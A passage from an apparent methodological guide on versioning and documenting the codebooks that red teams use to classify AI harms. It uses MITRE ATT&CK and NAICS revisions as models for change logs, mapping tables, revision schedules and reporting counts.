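A dropped code can also come back. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, version 20 of ATT&CK restores Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, a technique for attacking mobile phones last included in version 11. MITRE replaced version 11 in October 2022, so the technique was missing for four years. A count of zero for those years would reflect its absence from the catalog, not what attackers did. A team that keeps its retired entries can at least restore the old definition word for word.

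### Version numbers and change logs

MITRE's *Version History* gives the whole catalog a two-part version number. The first part goes up with each major release, and the second with minor releases that correct typos or data. MITRE also keeps old copies of the website online, back to version 3 from 2018. A red team can use the same scheme, raising the first number whenever a change could alter a coder's decision. Renaming the category "dangerous instructions" could do that, so it would move a codebook from version 1.0 to 2.0 rather than 1.1.

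When a language model applies the codebook, even correcting a typo may change the labels. Pham, White and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Locally Hosted Low-Cost LLMs for Qualitative Content Analysis of Engineering Curricula*, had a small model revise and apply a codebook of 40 codes for university courses, and they warn that minor differences in wording can change its output. The team should therefore treat every edit to the text the model receives as a new version until a rerun on old attempts shows that the labels stay the same.

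A date can't replace a version number. MITRE's list of versions has no entry for the period from 31 March to 7 July 2020, so the date of a report from that May doesn't show which version it used. The problem is larger at the US Census Bureau, which sorts businesses using the North American Industry Classification System. *The Census Bureau's Implementation of the 2022 North American Industry Classification System* sets out a gradual changeover. The bureau published its first figures under the 2022 edition in January 2024 and expects most of its programs to have switched by the end of 2027, but the Commodity Flow Survey will switch only in 2030. For several years, tables the bureau publishes in the same month may follow different editions.

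The change log is a dated list of changes to the codebook. Each entry should name the operation, the codes involved and the memo explaining why, and should note whether anyone recoded earlier data. For the small team's split, the entry could be: "4 March. Split C03 into C07 and C08. First round not recoded. See memo of 4 March." If the entry doesn't name the operation, a reader has to compare two versions of the codebook to work out whether the team split a code, moved a boundary or only tidied the wording.

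Software can produce part of the log. MITRE publishes a detailed change log that gives the old and new value of every altered field, in one format for people and another for programs. The list is complete, but it doesn't explain why the fields changed. MITRE gave its reasons for splitting Defense Evasion in a blog post a month before the release. A red team needs to keep its reasons where they will remain available after the people who wrote them leave. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which reorganizations disrupted the institutional memory of responsible AI teams.

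Documents kept separately from the codebook also go out of date. MITRE's page on relationship types limits sub-techniques to the catalog's sections on company networks and mobile devices, but version 19 added them to the section on industrial control systems. A team can reduce this risk by releasing the codebook, the coders' instructions, the log and the mapping table together under one version number.

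### Mapping tables

A mapping table lists every link between the codes of one version and the codes of the next. It does for two versions of one codebook what a correspondence table does for two organizations. The small team's table uses the first-round counts of successful attempts:

| Version 1 code | First-round count | Version 2 code | Attempts that belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| C01 Harassment | 20 | C05 Harassment | 20 |
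| C02 Dangerous instructions | 16 | C06 Dangerous information | 16 |
| C03 Privacy violation | 24 | C07 Personal data disclosure | At least 13 |
| | | C08 Sensitive inference | At most 11 |
| C04 Other | 20 | C05 Harassment | At least 1 |
| | | C06 Dangerous information | At least 1 |
| | | C08 Sensitive inference | Unknown |
| | | C09 Impersonation | Unknown |
| | | C10 Other | Unknown |

The table shows where to start recoding the first round. The 20 attempts under "other" map to five codes, so rereading them would resolve more uncertainty than rereading any other group.

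Statistical offices publish the same kind of table under the name concordance. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Concordances* has files that link each edition of NAICS to the previous one in both directions, going back to the 1987 classification that NAICS replaced. For recent editions, it also has files that list only the changes. Another file links the 2002 edition directly to the 1987 classification, though a user could also go through the 1997 edition.

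A direct table is worth the effort because going through an intermediate version can create false links. The larger invented team moved 10 scam instructions from dangerous instructions to fraud in version 2. If version 3 then moved fake charity appeals from fraud to their own code, someone who followed the links from version 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 would conclude that dangerous instructions might have contained fake charity appeals, even though none of the 10 attempts that moved was an appeal.

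A concordance shows which codes connect but not how many cases follow each connection. *New Comparative and Bridge Statistics From 2022 Economic Census Now Available* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025) announces "bridge" tables that supply those numbers for the 2022 edition. The tables break down each affected industry into its parts under the other edition and give the number of firms and employees and the value of sales in each part, which users need as weights to convert a count. The bureau also published its 2022 results under the 2017 codes, so users could compare the two censuses without conversion. A red team can do the same for one round after each revision by coding the new attempts under the old version too.

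### What to store with each attempt

The codebook version should appear on every coded record, not only on the report's cover. In the incel wiki study by Chen and colleagues, the citations coded under the old rules made up two whole sections, so the team could identify them by section. If a batch mixes old and new codes, only a version number on each record can distinguish them.

When a team recodes an attempt, it should add the new code and keep the old one. If the larger team had overwritten its labels when it recoded round 1, someone checking its published figure of 150 harassment cases would have found 105 in the file and concluded that the report was wrong. The team would also have lost the pairs of labels it needs to calculate a comparability ratio.

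If a language model does the coding, the record also needs the exact model, prompt and settings. The prompt can change when the codebook doesn't. Jiang and colleagues logged their own definition and the model's instructions in separate columns. Their last revision added an example to the instructions but left the definition unchanged, so a log of the definition alone would not have shown the revision.

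A product name may not identify the model, since a company can update or withdraw what it sells under that name. Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by running an open model on their own hardware with fixed settings. After each round of revision, their program saved the proposed change, the accepted wording, the reasons, the results and the agreement with human coders. When they raised the limit from five rounds to fifteen, the number of codes on which the model matched the human labels perfectly rose from 15 to 22. The model was given its earlier mistakes before each revision, so some of that gain may not carry over to new courses.

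Good documentation lets a reader find problems that the researchers don't mention. Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find Reddit posts by people seeking help with scams. They published the prompt and tested it on 698 posts, half of them relevant. The model found 98 percent of the relevant posts, and 68 percent of the posts it flagged were relevant, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 46 percent of the irrelevant ones. Yet it flagged only 13,800 of the 637,600 posts in the full collection, or about 2 percent. The irrelevant test posts must have been much harder to reject than ordinary ones, probably because the researchers had picked the candidates by searching for words such as "scam". The test figures are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how many of the 13,800 were relevant,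 and the researchers checked posts by hand instead.

### Letting the codebook grow

These practices make a revision traceable, but each revision still takes coding time and adds error to comparisons across versions. The larger team's dual-coded sample takes about 13 hours, so four revisions a year would take about 53 hours and monthly revisions about 160. If the comparability ratio estimated at each revision has a standard error of 10 percent of its value, and the errors are independent, converting a count through four revisions multiplies four ratios and gives a standard error of about √4 × 10, or 20 percent. The 95 percent interval would then extend about 40 percent either way, too wide to detect most changes in harm.

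Statistical agencies face the same tradeoff. The U.S. Census Bureau's *NAICS Update Process Fact Sheet* weighs the disruption to users when data are no longer comparable against the consequences of a classification that misses important changes in the economy. The usual compromise is to revise on a schedule and leave the codes unchanged in between. The United States, Canada and Mexico revise NAICS every five years, in years ending in 2 and 7. MITRE has published a main release of ATT&CK every April and October since 2021. For a red team, the natural schedule is to revise between rounds, or every few rounds if the rounds are short.

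A second way to protect a series is to keep a small set of broad categories stable and let the codes beneath them change. Statistics Canada's *What We Heard Report* explains that NAICS has several levels, and that each country can make its own changes at the most detailed one, the six-digit industries. A red team could publish the broad categories as its long-term series and use the detailed codes to direct repairs. Each detailed code must belong to a single broad category, and each broad category needs its own "other" code, so that a new kind of harassment can get a code later without changing the total for harassment.

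Broad categories can change too. The 2022 edition of NAICS abolished the subsector for nonstore retailers, so an online shoe shop is now classified with other shoe shops. Counts were still comparable one level up, because online shops were part of retail trade before and after the change. The split of Defense Evasion also changed ATT&CK at its top level. A harm that fits no broad category is harder to deal with. The small team's impersonation code came out of "other", and no one who drew up version 1 could have prepared a heading for it.

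The third way is to run two codebooks at once. Coders give each attempt one code from a reporting codebook, which stays frozen until the next scheduled revision, and one from an exploratory codebook, which they can change at any time. The exploratory codes don't have to be subcategories of the reporting codes. For example, a coder could use one exploratory code for every reply that targets elderly people, whether its reporting code is impersonation, harassment or sensitive inference. The drawback is that coders have to make a second decision on every attempt.

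### The objection to freezing

A frozen codebook delays the recognition of new harms, and the delay can be long. Statistics Canada began consulting on the next Canadian edition of NAICS in August 2023, and its *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) schedules the release for January 2027, almost three and a half years later. Even with releases every six months, a new kind of attack goes three months on average without its own category if it is equally likely to appear at any time. Suppose testers discover in the first week of a round that the system will write convincing fake emergency alerts. If the team files these under "other" until the round ends, managers who read only the chart will not learn of the new harm.

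A team can record a new code at once without adding it to the published series. For example, a coder can add "fake emergency alerts" to the exploratory codebook that day, tell the engineers, and apply the code to every later attempt that fits. In the reporting codebook, the same attempts stay under "other". When the team decides at the next revision whether to add the code to the series, it already has a count for most of the round. Until then, the report can mention the new harm in the text, with the number of cases and the date coding began.

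This answers most of the objection, but it needs some discipline. A coder with a new working code in mind may read the reporting codes differently and send borderline cases to "other" that she would earlier have put under dangerous information, so she should choose the reporting code first. The working code's count also starts on the day someone thought of the code, so it misses earlier cases unless the team rereads its "other" attempts. People also give most attention to the harms that have a line on the chart. If a new harm is severe, the team shouldn't wait for the scheduled revision. It can revise early, accept the extra dual coding and mark the break in the counts.

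### What a published count should state

This documentation helps readers only if the report includes it. Interviews like those of Ren and colleagues can't establish how often red-team reports name a codebook version, and Kaur's review of nine public documents is too small to estimate a rate. There is reason to expect omissions. Ren and colleagues note that organizations have strong incentives not to disclose red-team results, because the results could damage their reputations. But a company that won't publish transcripts can still publish its definitions and a version number, and MLCommons already requires anyone reporting a result on its safety benchmark to include the version number.

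The larger team could report its finding in two sentences: "In round 2, testers made 2,000 attempts, of which 500 succeeded, and coders assigned 110 of the successes to harassment under codebook version 2. In round 1, also 2,000 attempts with 500 successes, the figure was 105 after recoding under version 2 (published earlier as 150 under version 1)." The rest can go in a note. Together, the report and the note should state:

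- the codebook version, and where to read it
- the unit of analysis, and whether an attempt can have several codes
- the number of attempts, including failures, and the denominator of every rate
- the model version, its settings and the dates of testing
- the instructions to testers, and whether they used fixed prompts
- who or what assigned the codes, with the model and prompt if it was a language model, and the agreement or error rates measured on the same round
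- for any comparison with an earlier count, whether the team recoded the old data, estimated a ratio, combined codes or declared a break
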